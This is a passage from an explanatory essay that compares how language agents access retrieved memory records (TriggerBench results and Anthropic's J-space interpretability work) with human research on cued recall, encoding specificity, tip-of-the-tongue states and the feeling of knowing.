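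Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss in the second row to search, because most triggers are too unlike their constraints for embeddings to match them. The Letta version avoids some of this loss by copying important facts into always-visible memory. However, GPT-4.1 missed 26.6% of ordinary triggers even when it had the full dialogue, and relying on search added only 4.5 percentage points. When the dialogue was 40,000 tokens long, it missed 48.8% with all the text visible, and search added 12.7 points. For this model, failing to use visible text was the larger problem. Search failures would probably matter more in an agent with years of records, since the basic dialogues average only 2,500 tokens and leave little for a search to miss.

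Factors other than length also make a model overlook a constraint. In another experiment, the reasoning version of Qwen3 had to solve a competition mathematics problem between the constraint and the trigger. It gave the warning about 76% of the time after problems that took it around 3,000 tokens, and about 40% after those that took 50,000. Among attempts of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, it gave the warning 47.1% of the time when it had solved the problem and 37.8% when it had not. Zhang and colleagues conclude that unprompted use depends on spare reasoning capacity. The comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that a failed attempt also leaves more confusing text in the window.

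### What a model is ready to say

These scores measure what models do with visible text, but not what happens between reading and answering. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a way to study that. They looked for representations that Claude models are ready to report, then tested whether the models also reason with them.

At each token position, a model keeps a long vector of numbers that the layers read and update in turn. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into a score for every token it could output next. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, connects the vector at a middle layer to those outputs. It measures how a tiny change to the middle vector would change the final one, both at the same position and at every later position. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over many positions in 1,000 texts:

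J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_middle(t), over positions t′ ≥ t and over texts

They then applied the result to the middle vector from a new text:

lens(h_middle) = softmax(W · norm(J · h_middle))

Here W is the model's matrix for turning a final vector into token scores, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into proportions. The result is a ranked list of words that the vector tends to make the model produce, now or later.

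The averaging removes effects that are specific to one text. Gurnee and colleagues describe what is left as "poised to be spoken about, should the occasion arise". This is weaker than what Block meant by "poised", because a model can be disposed to say a word in some context or other without being on the verge of saying it. Still, these representations are active while the model is processing the text, unlike a dormant record in a database.

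Every token in the model's vocabulary has its own J-lens vector. The *J-space* is the set of all sums of a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal activity at any layer, but it has a large effect on what the model reports and infers.

Gurnee and colleagues showed this by swapping one concept for another. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the J-lens, although it was in neither the text nor the answer. When they replaced the spider component with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the vector unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time. The same swap, from France to China, changed the model's answers about the country's capital,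 language and continent. In a larger test of this kind, though, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, and swaps tended to fail where the original concept had been weak in the J-lens.

Other information affects the output without going through J-space. While the model read a Spanish passage, Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in J-space. The model then said that the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. But it still continued the passage in Spanish.

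A test involving line lengths is closer to the problem of retrieval. To continue a text with fixed-width lines, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. When Claude was only continuing such a text, it broke the lines in the right places, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When asked how long a line was, it answered "46", and numbers did appear. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65" but did not change where the model broke lines. The model used the character count in both tasks, but the count entered J-space only when the model had to report it or reason from it. Gurnee and colleagues do not know what mechanism causes a representation to enter J-space.

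They also removed the ten strongest J-lens components at each position, across a range of layers. With the most severe removal, accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step, like the one about spiders, fell almost to zero. The model could still classify the sentiment of a text or find an answer in a passage nearly as well as before. They kept the components for any token the model was about to output, so the answer itself may still have passed through J-space in these tasks.

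None of these experiments used records from an external store, but finding an answer in a passage is much like answering "does the user keep a cat?" from a retrieved record. The lily request is more like the question about spiders, because the model has to supply a step that isn't in the text. A model could therefore be very good at finding answers in a record but poor at supplying a missing step when given the same record. Writing out the steps helps, since removing J-space components hurt performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. This fits the better results of reasoning models on TriggerBench, though nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

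J-space also holds far less than the context window. Gurnee and colleagues had the model read lists of unrelated words and checked the J-lens at every comma. Only about six of the words read so far were in J-space at a time, and only one or two in any single layer. An agent that retrieves twenty unrelated records would have all of them in its window, but probably only a few in J-space at any moment.

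### Is J-space a workspace?

According to the paper's title, these representations form a global workspace. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of workspace theory, largely agree. They call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research" and think J-space meets their criterion of global availability, meaning that a system can select a piece of information and use it flexibly. They wrote at Anthropic's invitation, and some of their questions led to new experiments in the paper.

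Dehaene and Naccache also stress several differences from the brain. They don't think Gurnee and colleagues have fully demonstrated ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace, in Claude. After an early draft of the commentary, the Anthropic team gave the model inputs that blended two country names. Early layers followed the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through, the model settled on one country or the other. This is closer to ignition, but Dehaene and Naccache say it is still unclear whether the workspace has the same limits as a human one.

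Another difference is that the brain keeps information active through loops between regions. A language model passes information through its layers in one direction, and can extend its thinking only by writing tokens and reading them back. Tait concludes in *Working Memory or Global Workspace* that language models have no workspace, because nothing broadcasts information back to earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that a deep stack of layers can serve the same function as several rounds of a loop. Without loops, a retrieved record's content doesn't have to stay active, but the model has to look it up again with attention each time it needs it.

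Dehaene and Naccache also note that Claude lacks lasting episodic memory, because a conversation doesn't change the connections in the model. An external store preserves records between conversations, but it doesn't change the connections either, so the model has to read every record afresh.

One of the tests they proposed resembles TriggerBench. Animals and people can learn without conscious access to link two events that overlap in time, but they seem to need it to link events separated by a second or two. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic suggested a version for Claude in which the first word of a sequence determines the last. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with some unrelated words in between. Preliminary results suggest that removing J-space components makes the model worse at predicting the last word across longer gaps, but not when the two words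 are adjacent. If these results are confirmed, J-space may be part of what a model needs to connect a trigger with a much earlier constraint.

Other invited reviewers, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, were more cautious in Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They accept that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning, but are less sure that these form the single unified stream a workspace would require. Different representations might become available through separate mechanisms and affect different kinds of reasoning. A record would then not have to reach any single place, and it could be available for one kind of task but not another.

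In the same collection, Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internals of models, reports a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B. Several results held up, including some on concepts shared between languages. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or a weaker model. On questions with an unstated middle step, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the middle step, so this result is weaker evidence that the model was reasoning through that step. Nanda still accepts the main claim that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results.

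The neuroscientist Erik Hoel rejects the comparison with consciousness in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, calling J-space an unfalsifiable way of tracking it. AXRLab's *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* quotes his complaint that the paper drops most requirements for a workspace except those that naturally accompany reportability. He has a point about reportability, because the J-lens selects representations by their effect on what the model says. But that selection didn't guarantee that changing "spider" to "ant" would change the number of legs in the model's answer, so the results on reasoning are more informative than those on reportability. They are also the results that matter for access to a record, which doesn't depend on whether the model is conscious.

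A later result is a bigger problem for the view that a model gains access to a record in J-space. *A Bag of Concepts?* (November 2026) tested whether J-space links concepts to their roles, such as who did something and to whom. Changing representations in J-space did not affect how models assigned roles, although it did affect what two of the three models output about roles. So J-space might contain "user", "sister" and "cat" without determining which person keeps the cat. The sentence in the context window specifies who does, so a model that gets this right must be using more than a collection of concepts in J-space.

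### Where access could end

There are at least four points at which one could say that the agent has accessed a retrieved record.

| End point | Has the agent accessed the cat record during the lily request? | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the window | Yes, as soon as the software inserts it | Models often fail to use visible text that nobody asks about |
| Attended | Yes, if any attention weight is enough | Someone has to choose how much weight counts |
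| In the workspace | Only if its content enters J-space or something similar | Models also use information that doesn't enter |
| Used | Only if it affects the model's reasoning or answer | The right effect may be that the model says nothing |

A record is much easier to access when it is in the context window, but TriggerBench is strong evidence that being in the window is not itself access. Attention doesn't provide a clear alternative test. In the standard design, every visible token gets some weight, so without a threshold "attended" means the same as "in the window". A high weight isn't enough either, because later layers may not use the information.

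Entry into the workspace is a better candidate definition of access for deliberate reasoning, and a J-lens reading might reveal that a model had thought of the cat even if its answer didn't mention it. But workspace entry is too narrow as a general definition. Claude broke lines correctly using a character count that never appeared in J-space, and a model might follow a retrieved note about a user's preferred spelling in the same automatic way. The note might not be access conscious in Block's sense, but it would still have guided the agent's behavior.

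A record in the context window is best described as accessed when the model uses it. One can test for use by changing the record and seeing whether the output changes. This works even when the model should stay silent. Many TriggerBench scenarios have two versions, one in which a warning is still needed and one in which later turns have made it unnecessary. A model that warns in the first version and stays silent in the second has responded to those later turns.

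Zhang and colleagues report averages, not results for each pair, but the averages limit how often GPT-4.1 could have got both cases in a pair right. In scenarios about rules, it gave the warning in 96.2% of cases where it was needed and kept quiet in 78.2% of cases where it wasn't, so it must have done both in at least 74.4% of scenarios (96.2 + 78.2 − 100). In scenarios about objects and other changes of state, the figures were 57.4% and 82.4%, so it did both in between 39.8% and 57.4% of scenarios, even though every relevant sentence was in the context window.

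## Cued and uncued recall in human memory

A model that fails to mention the cello in the taxi can usually still give the cello's location when asked. Similarly, a person who has forgotten half of a shopping list may remember the lemons as soon as a friend mentions fruit. Psychologists have studied this kind of failure since the 1960s, and it is the closest human counterpart to a record that no query has matched.

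Most explanations of forgetting at that time assumed that when a person failed to recall a word from a list, either its trace in memory had decayed or later words had pushed it out. In a computer model of verbal learning that Edward Feigenbaum described in 1961, nothing was destroyed, and forgetting occurred because learned material became "inaccessible in a large and growing association network".

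In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) tested whether this happens in people. They called a word *available* if it was still stored in memory, and *accessible* if the person could retrieve it under the conditions of the test. This sense of "available" is much weaker than the availability for control that Chalmers had in mind.

### Recall with and without category names

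The experiment used 929 high-school students in the Toronto area. Each heard a recorded list of 12, 24 or 48 words, with one, two or four words from each category. Each category's name came before its words, as in "crimes—treason, theft" or "professions—engineer, lawyer". The students knew they had to remember the words but not the category names.

Immediately afterwards, half the students in each class received a sheet listing the category names, and the other half received a sheet of numbered blank lines. Nobody knew in advance which sheet they would get. The two groups had heard the same recording under the same instructions, so on average they must have had the same words in memory when the test began, and any difference in their scores had to come from retrieval.

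The category names helped with all nine types of list, although the difference for the 12-word list with four words per category was small enough to be chance. They helped most with the list of 48 words from 48 categories, where students with the names recalled about 35 words and students without them recalled fewer than 16. The smallest reliable gain was for the 24-word list with four words per category, where students averaged 15.1 words with the names and 13.4 without them.

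A student who reads "four-footed animals" might write "cow" as a guess, so Tulving and Pearlstone estimated how much guessing could have added to the scores. On the list with the smallest reliable gain from category names, students who saw the names wrote 3.1 more words, right or wrong, than students who didn't. People who say whatever a category name brings to mind produce a given word from this list about 5.2% of the time. Guessing should have added about 3.1 × 0.052 = 0.16 correct words, but the gain was 1.7. The estimate is rough, but guessing is an even less likely explanation for the list of 48 categories. At the average rate for all the lists, 6.5%, a student who guessed once per category would get about three words right, whereas the gain was almost 20.

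All the students then took a second test with the category names. Those who had taken the first test without the names now recalled more words than before from every list except the 12-word one with four words per category, so the same students could retrieve words they had failed to recall a few minutes earlier. They still did not recall quite as many as the students who had seen the names on both tests. Tulving and Pearlstone did not try to explain the remaining gap, because taking the first test might have changed what the students had in memory.

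They did examine how the names helped, by splitting each score into two parts:

words recalled = categories reached × words recalled per category reached

A category counts as reached if the student recalls at least one word from it. For the six lists with more than one word per category, students recalled an average of 2.32 words per category reached, whether or not they were given the category names. The names therefore helped students reach more categories, but not recall more words from each one. Doubling the list from 24 words to 48 also made almost no difference to the number of words recalled per category reached (2.21 and 2.18).

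Students who didn't think of crimes recalled neither "treason" nor "theft", while those who did recalled about as many of the crime words as students who had read the category name. Students with blank lines also grouped their answers by category, following a word with another from the same category about nine times in ten. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that recall involves two largely independent processes, one that reaches a group of items and another that retrieves items from the group.

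### The general cue in uncued recall

The students with blank lines also had a cue, since they knew they had to recall the list they had just heard. Richardson-Klavehn and Bjork (1988), in *Measures of Memory*, point out that the instructions in ordinary recall tests refer to an event in the person's own past, for example by mentioning when and where it happened. People can use such an instruction to work out which part of their past to search, even if it doesn't mention crimes or animals.

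*Working memory capacity and retrieval limitations from long-term memory* (Unsworth, Spillers and Brewer, 2012) describes a model in which the person continues the search by using the general cue to come up with more specific ones, such as category names, and then using each specific cue to find words. A person given a sheet of category names can skip the first stage.

The general cue may include a sense of time. Ward and Tan (2023) argue in *The role of rehearsal and reminding* that memory associates each word with a mental context that changes gradually as the list goes on. On their account, the context at the end of the list serves as a cue and best matches the words the person heard or rehearsed most recently, which would explain why people are good at recalling the end of a list. According to *Visual memory*, recalling one item also brings back the context in which the person met it,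 and this context becomes part of the cue for the next item. Uncued recall is therefore better described as a series of cued recalls in which the person supplies every cue after the first.

Some people are better than others at supplying these cues. Unsworth and colleagues compared 30 students who scored high on tests of working memory with 30 who scored low. Giving both groups category names raised the low scorers' recall by 10 percentage points and the high scorers' by 4. The low scorers' difficulty was therefore partly that they had trouble coming up with cues, but they still recalled less than the high scorers when both groups had the names.

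The results for separate lists are more puzzling. When students had studied the words grouped under their category names, seeing the names at the test raised the high scorers' recall from 59% to 73% and the low scorers' from 47% to 64%. When they had studied the words in random order without the names, seeing the names at the test didn't reliably change the low scorers' recall, and the high scorers recalled less with them (64%) than without them (71%). Everyone took the lists in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have contributed. But the results fit a principle that Tulving and other psychologists had proposed decades earlier, that a cue's usefulness depends on what happened during study.

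### Encoding specificity

In its strict form, the *encoding specificity* hypothesis is that a cue can help someone retrieve an item only if they encoded the item in relation to that cue. The rival *associative continuity* hypothesis is that a strong association from general knowledge is enough. "White" makes most people think of "black", so under this hypothesis it should help them recall that "black" was on a list, whatever they were thinking about when they read it.

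Thomson and Tulving (1970), in *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*, compared the two hypotheses by giving students 24 words to remember, each with a strong cue and a weak cue. On average, a strong cue makes people think of the word 42% of the time, and a weak cue 1% of the time. For BLACK, the strong cue was "white" and the weak cue was "train". In the first experiment, 180 students studied the words either alone, with weak cues, or with strong cues, and then tried to recall them under one of several conditions. The table gives the average number of words they recalled.

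| Cue during study | No cue at test | Weak cue at test | Strong cue at test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.1 | 11.1 | 19.0 |
| Weak | 10.7 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| Strong | 12.2 | 9.2 | 20.2 |

Weak cues helped only students who had studied with them. Other students recalled about three fewer words with a weak cue than with no cue. The crucial test was of students who studied with a weak cue ("train") and then saw a strong one ("white"). Under the strict encoding hypothesis, the strong cue should not have helped them, and they should have scored about 10.7. If only association mattered, they should have scored about 19. They scored 13.9, which supports neither hypothesis.

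Thomson and Tulving suspected that some students had ignored the weak cues and studied the words in their own way. In a second experiment, they first gave students two or three lists with the same weak cues at study and at test, so that the students would learn to rely on them. These students recalled 18.3 words per list on the first two lists. When the experimenters switched to strong cues without warning, recall fell to about 5.5 words, no better than the 7.1 words recalled by students who unexpectedly got no cues. Students who had studied the words alone recalled more than 16 words with the same strong cues, compared with their usual 11.

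Because the switch might have confused people, the third experiment mixed strong and weak cues in every list and marked each cue on the final test as old or new. People recalled 73% of the words they had studied with a weak cue when the test gave the same cue, but 33% when it gave a new strong cue. Thomson and Tulving judged 33% to be about the normal level for recall without cues, though this experiment had no uncued condition to confirm it. People recalled 3% of the words they had studied with a strong cue when the test gave a new weak cue. Thomson and Tulving admit that this asymmetry fits the rival hypothesis better than their own, because under their hypothesis a new cue should fail whether it is strong or weak.

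The three experiments are good evidence that the way someone studies a word affects which cues will later help, but weaker evidence that no other cue can help. Strong cues raised recall from 14.1 words to 19.0 among students who had not seen those cues during study. Thomson and Tulving can say that these students had thought of "white" themselves when they read BLACK. That is plausible, but nobody observed what the students were thinking. A similar explanation is possible whenever a new cue works, so the strict hypothesis is hard to refute.

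Later research extended the more modest claim beyond pairs of words. Koriat's (2000) review, *Control Processes in Remembering*, describes divers who learned words on land or underwater and recalled them better where they had learned them. People who learned something while drunk remembered it better when drunk again. Imagining the original surroundings may help almost as much as returning to them, and police interviewers use this technique with witnesses.

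### Recalling words without recognising them

*When is recall higher than recognition?* (Tulving, 1968) reports cases in which a word was a worse cue for its own memory than another word was. Sixteen students studied 48 word pairs, such as TOOTH-ACHE and AIR-PORT, until they could give the second word of every pair in response to the first, twice in a row without a mistake. They then received a sheet with the 48 second words mixed among 48 new ones, and had unlimited time to tick the words they had learned. On average they missed 4.6 of the 48, although they had just recalled them all. They ticked less than one new word on average, so they were not being careless. Tulving explains that TOOTH gave them better access to the memory than ACHE did by itself.

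Tulving and Thomson reported a more striking version in 1973. Koriat explains that people who had studied "cold" together with "ground" sometimes produced "cold" in response to "hot", but then failed to recognise it as a word from the list. Koriat compares this to failing to recognise an acquaintance in an unfamiliar place. Muter (1978), in *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory*, found the same effect without a study list. In that experiment, 54 people were tested on famous surnames and failed to recognise 53.4% of the names that they later recalled with cues.

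These cases are also a reason to be careful with cued recall scores. Ozubko, Sirianni and colleagues (2021), in *Recallable but not recognizable*, asked students to study 24 words and then to produce a word on each trial of a test, saying each time whether it came from the list. When the cues were strong associates, the students called 22% of the studied words they produced "new". Without cues, they did this for 7%, and most students made no such errors.

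In a second experiment, Ozubko and colleagues didn't ask whether each word was old or new, and students produced about as many studied words as before. They infer that students in ordinary tests of cued recall also sometimes produce the right word without remembering having seen it, and that these failures are counted as successes. They suggest that studying a word can *prime* it, so that it comes to mind more easily when a related cue appears, even if the person doesn't remember the list at all. Some of the words may also have been guesses, because people who hadn't studied anything produced the target word 58% of the time when given the cue.

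### Cue and query, point by point

A retrieval query does for an agent roughly what a cue does for a person. The table sets out the main parallels.

| | Human recall | Language agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What starts retrieval | A category name, a related word, or the instruction to remember | A retrieval query |
| Who supplies it | An experimenter, the situation, or the person | The user, or the model when it writes its own query |
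| Encoding | How the person understood the item and what they related it to | How the system worded and indexed the record |
| Category name | "Crimes" printed on the sheet | "Pets" in a query or in a visible list of topics |
| General cue | "The list you just heard" | "Our earlier conversations", or a score for recency |
| Too many items for one cue | People recall a smaller share of them | The top-k cut excludes some of them |

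In a cued-recall experiment, the person who chooses the cue already knows the answer. Tulving and Pearlstone wrote "crimes" on the sheet because "treason" was on the list. The direct question "does the user keep a cat?" has the same advantage, since only someone who already has cats in mind would ask it. Koriat notes that almost all memory experiments use questions posed by someone else, so psychologists know much less about the cues people produce for themselves. He also thinks that remembering in daily life is usually more like cued recall, because the situation in which a person needs a memory tends to supply cues for it.

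The lily request is an exception to Koriat's generalisation because it creates a need for the cat record but supplies cues to records about dinners and tables. The agent is therefore worse off than a student given no cues, and more like one who studied BLACK with "white" and was then cued with "train".

Encoding corresponds to the writing and indexing of the record. Suppose that, when the user first mentioned the cat, the system had written "check flowers and table plants for safety, because the user keeps a cat". In the toy example from the first section, we might give this record the invented vector (2, 5). Its cosine with the lily request (1, 5) is then

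(2×1 + 5×5) / (√29 × √26) = 27 / 27.46 = 0.983

If the new version replaced the original record, it would rank third of the four, so a search with k = 3 would return it. But its cosine with the direct question (5, 1) would be 15 / 27.46 = 0.546, compared with 0.999 for the original wording. Thomson and Tulving's students faced a similar trade-off, since studying with weak cues made those cues more useful and strong cues less useful. The system could keep both versions, but it would first have to predict that flowers, among the many things that can harm a cat, might matter.

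A category name corresponds to a query about a general topic, such as "does the user have any pets?" The model has to think of pets to write that query, and thinking of the category was also the step where the students who were given no cues failed in Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment.

A designer could help an agent recall its records by keeping a list of topics in its always-visible memory, much like the category names printed on some students' recall sheets. A count of records, such as Cloudflare's "42 entries indexed", would probably help less. Tulving and Pearlstone told every student in advance how many words and categories the list contained, but students given blank sheets still missed many categories.

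Broad cues can also hinder recall. *Controlling unwanted memories* quotes a principle from the psychologists Watkins and Watkins that people become less likely to recall an item as the number of items under its cue increases. On the 48-word list with four words per category, students with the category names recalled 65% of the words in each category they reached. An agent that searches for "pets" in a store with thirty records about a dog may likewise miss the only one about the cat. The limit is stricter for the agent, because with k = 3 it never receives the fourth-ranked record, whereas a person might recall any of the thirty.

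### Where the comparison fails

No one can read a person's memory directly, the way a developer can read an agent's database. Tulving and Pearlstone could infer that a word was stored only if students recalled it under some other condition, so their results gave only a minimum for how much was stored. People may have a feeling of knowing something they can't recall, but they can't inspect their memory to check.

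Some agents can do the same, for example by opening every file in a memory folder, as long as the whole store fits in the context window.

A standard vector search is also more consistent than human recall. It computes similarity with a fixed function, so the same query returns the same records as long as the store hasn't changed. In one experiment Koriat describes, people tried to recall a list three times in succession, and only about half of the words were recalled all three times. In another, people spent an hour a day trying to name their high-school classmates, and were still coming up with new names after ten hours. A person can therefore benefit from trying again with the same cue, but an agent has to change the query.

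An embedding network applies the same learned associations to every record, so an agent's search is more like the associative continuity hypothesis than like encoding specificity. Suppose a user mentions liking the colour black while discussing a train journey, and the system stores only "the user likes black". A query about white would probably match this record better than a query about trains, because the record contains nothing about the journey. For a person, the train might be the better cue. A system that stores the whole conversation keeps more of the original context, but only what was put into words.

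Recognition failure also has no direct equivalent in this kind of search. If the system embeds queries and records in the same way, a query that repeats a record word for word has the maximum cosine similarity with it, 1. So a record's own text is always its best cue, whereas Tulving's students sometimes recalled a word when given its partner and then failed to recognize the word itself.

Finally, human recall changes memory. Koriat reports that retrieving something makes it easier to retrieve again. Ward and Tan had people say aloud whatever they were rehearsing, and found that they were more likely to recall words they had rehearsed often or recently. Reading a record from a database doesn't have to change it, though designers can add such an effect, for instance by counting each retrieval as a new use when they score recency. This makes agents easier to study. Tulving and Pearlstone had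 to compare different groups of students because a first test could affect a second. With an agent, a researcher can send the direct question and the lily request to identical copies of one store and attribute any difference in the results to the query.

### What one cue shows about another

Despite these differences, two inferences from the human experiments carry over to agents. The first is that failing to recall something with one cue doesn't show that the information has been lost. If an agent recommends lilies to a cat owner, its record about the cat may be intact or gone. Tulving and Pearlstone accepted that some words might have decayed, and even with the category names, students missed about 13 of the 48 words on the longest list. With people, the only way to find out is to try better cues, but with an agent, someone can look in the store.

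Recalling a word with one cue doesn't show that the person could have recalled it with a different cue or none. A student who writes "treason" on seeing "crimes" must normally have had the word in memory a minute earlier, but she might well have been unable to produce it with a blank sheet. Tulving and Pearlstone's argument depends on this distinction between having a word in memory and being able to recall it without the cue. If recall with the category names proved that the words were also accessible without them, there would have been no difference in accessibility to explain the students' scores. They describe information as inaccessible "under a given set of recall conditions", so for them accessibility is relative to the cues present.

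The same applies to the cat record. Retrieving it with the direct question is excellent evidence that the record is stored and that the index works, but not that the agent had access to it while answering the question about lilies, because that request ranked the record last. An agent can therefore get a perfect score on a memory test of direct questions, but the test doesn't measure what the agent can retrieve when nobody mentions the record's subject.

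## Tip-of-the-tongue states and searches that nearly succeed

Someone struggling to think of an actor's name can be sure of knowing it and feel that it is about to come back. Psychologists call this a *tip-of-the-tongue state*. The person notices that the name is missing, whereas a student who left "treason" off a blank recall sheet may not have noticed the gap. Alan Brown's *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience* (1991) reports that nearly everyone has the experience, about once a week, and that proper names often bring it on.

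An agent's search can also come close to a record without returning it. But a person in a tip-of-the-tongue state has a sign that there is something to find, and it isn't obvious what would give an agent that sign.

### Partial recall of rare words

In *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon*, Brown and McNeill (1966) tried to induce tip-of-the-tongue states by reading definitions of 49 rare words, such as "sampan" and "nepotism", to 56 students at Harvard and Radcliffe. In earlier interviews, they had found the state easy to spot because the person seemed to be in "mild torment, something like the brink of a sneeze".

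Students raised their hands if they felt they knew a word and were about to recall it. They guessed its first letter and its number of syllables. They also wrote down any other words that came to mind, separating those that sounded like the missing word from those with a similar meaning. Then the experimenter read out the word, and the students noted whether it was the one they had been trying to recall.

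The students reported 360 such states. In 233 of them, the student recognised the experimenter's word or had already recalled the word they wanted, so Brown and McNeill could check the guesses. In the other 127, the student didn't accept the experimenter's word and never came up with another, so nothing confirmed that they knew a word, though they had felt sure they did.

In the 233 confirmed cases, students gave the right number of syllables 57% of the time, but always guessing three would have been right 42% of the time with these words. Brown and McNeill report 57% for the first letter too, although their counts for the different kinds of state add up to only 117 out of 233, or 50%. Either figure is far better than guessing. The other words that came to mind are further evidence, since those that students listed as similar in sound shared the target's first letter 49% of the time, compared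 with 8% for those listed as similar in meaning. For "sampan", the first list included "Saipan" and "sarong", and the second included "barge" and "houseboat".

Brown and McNeill explain this by comparing memory for words to a file of punched cards that a person can search by any feature. A definition of "sextant" brings up cards for navigational instruments, including one with the right definition but only part of the word, perhaps "S" at the start and "T" at the end. A second search, using those letters, brings up "secant" and "sextet", which the person rejects because their definitions don't match. Some students went on to recall the word without help, so Brown and McNeill suspect that the middle letters were on the card but were too faint to read at first.

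### Wrong words and how the state ends

In 138 of the 233 confirmed states, the student recognised the word when the experimenter read it, and in the other 95 the student recalled it before then. Students guessed the first letter correctly in 42% of the states that ended in recognition and 62% of those that ended in recall, so people who were closer to finding the word knew more about it. Alan Brown estimates that people resolve about half of such states while they are having them. The rate in this experiment was lower, perhaps partly because the experimenter supplied the answer once everyone had finished writing.

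Psychologists disagree about whether similar words help or hinder recall. In Brown and McNeill's model they help, because "secant" has some of the faint letters of "sextant" and makes them readable. Other psychologists have argued that a wrong word, which they call a "blocker" or "interloper", comes to mind and blocks the right one. One test is to read out a similar-sounding word along with the definition, such as "axial" with a definition of "alchemy", and see whether more people get stuck.

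In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) cite several experiments in which a partial cue, especially the word's first sound, often resolved the tip-of-the-tongue state. They connect this with the view that people get stuck because the link between a word's meaning and its sound is weak. These results are good evidence for a weak link, but they don't rule out blocking, since a whole wrong word might hinder recall even if its first sound alone would help.

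### What the feeling of knowing measures

A tip-of-the-tongue state is a strong form of the *feeling of knowing*, the judgement that something is in one's memory even though one can't recall it at the moment. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested how accurate these judgements are. People tried to recall a series of items, judged whether they would recognise the ones they had missed, and then took a recognition test. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, the judgements predicted fairly well which items people would recognise.

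Hart thought that people have a monitor that detects whether an item is in memory, even when they can't retrieve it. Such a monitor would let a person stop searching for an item that isn't stored, or avoid relearning one that is. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares it to the directory on a computer disk, which lists file names, so one can check whether a file exists without opening it.

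Koriat doesn't believe people have such a directory. On his *accessibility* account, people judge whether they know an item by trying to recall it, which brings fragments and associations to mind. The more that comes to mind, and the more easily, the stronger the feeling of knowing. People can't directly check whether this material is correct, so wrong fragments strengthen the feeling too. The feeling is usually accurate only because most of what people recall about something they have learned is correct.

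To test this, Koriat used a task that let him count right and wrong fragments separately. Thirty students each saw 40 strings of four consonants, such as TLBN, for one second each. After each string, they named the colours of words for 18 seconds, then reported as many letters as they could remember. They earned a point for each correct letter but nothing for that string if any reported letter was wrong, which discouraged guessing. They then rated their chance of recognising the string from 0 to 100 and tried to pick it out of eight.

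| Letters reported, right or wrong | Average feeling of knowing | Strings recognised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 17.9 | 11.6% |
| 1 | 20.8 | 53.2% |
| 2 | 40.1 | 51.2% |
| 3 | 63.7 | 69.7% |
| 4 | 87.6 | 90.0% |

The number of letters reported predicted recognition well because 88.8% of those letters were correct. When Koriat held the number of wrong letters constant, more correct letters tended to go with a stronger feeling and better recognition (correlations of 0.83 and 0.61 across the group averages). With the number of correct letters held constant, more wrong letters also went with a stronger feeling (0.76) but with worse recognition (−0.52). Twice, a student reported all four letters of the previous string instead of the current one, and the average rating in those two cases was 90.

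In a second experiment with five-letter strings, wrong letters again strengthened the feeling, but this time they had almost no relation to recognition (−0.03). The feeling was still somewhat sensitive to errors. When students in the first experiment reported four letters, they gave an average rating of 88.6 if all were correct and 82.0 if some were wrong. Koriat's explanation is that correct letters come to mind faster, and people take speed as a sign that they know the answer.

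Meaningless strings are unlike most of what people try to remember, and Koriat admits that these results are mainly correlations. Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, therefore used 95 general-knowledge questions, many chosen because they tend to produce wrong answers. He gave each question two scores:

accessibility = people who give any answer / people asked

accuracy = people who give the right answer / people who give any answer

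In an invented example, 100 people are asked for the capital of Australia, and 60 say Sydney while 20 say Canberra. The question's accessibility is 80%, but its accuracy is 25%. Koriat's account predicts that people who haven't settled on an answer to such a question will still have a strong feeling of knowing. In the experiment, the feeling increased with accessibility, whether or not people could recognise the right answer. The feeling predicted recognition for questions with high accuracy, but its correlation with recognition was zero or negative for questions with low accuracy.

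This is hard to explain if people have a monitor that detects the right answer directly. Koriat concludes that they have "no privileged access to the contents of their memory" beyond what they can retrieve. Consistent with this, Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) found in *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance* that a person's own feeling of knowing predicted their performance less well than the general difficulty of the question did.

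On a third account, the feeling depends on how familiar the question is. In experiments that Koriat reviews, showing people the words of a question beforehand strengthened the feeling, but showing them the answer didn't. This account could also be true, since a familiar question probably also brings more to mind.

### Searching from a vague description

Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, define the state as the subjective feeling that one can or will remember something. Whether an agent could have that feeling is a separate question, but we can compare people and agents on the state's other features: a target that really is in memory, partial knowledge of it, an indication of how close one is to retrieving it, and a search that continues after the first failure.

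The most obvious candidate for a tip-of-the-tongue state in a language agent is a query that returns the target's neighbours but not the target. Search engine researchers study a version of this in which a person who cannot quite recall an item describes it to a computer. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue Track* (Arguello, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this type from TREC, a long-running series of competitions for search systems. Each system received 622 descriptions and had to find the article matching each one among 6.4 million from Wikipedia.

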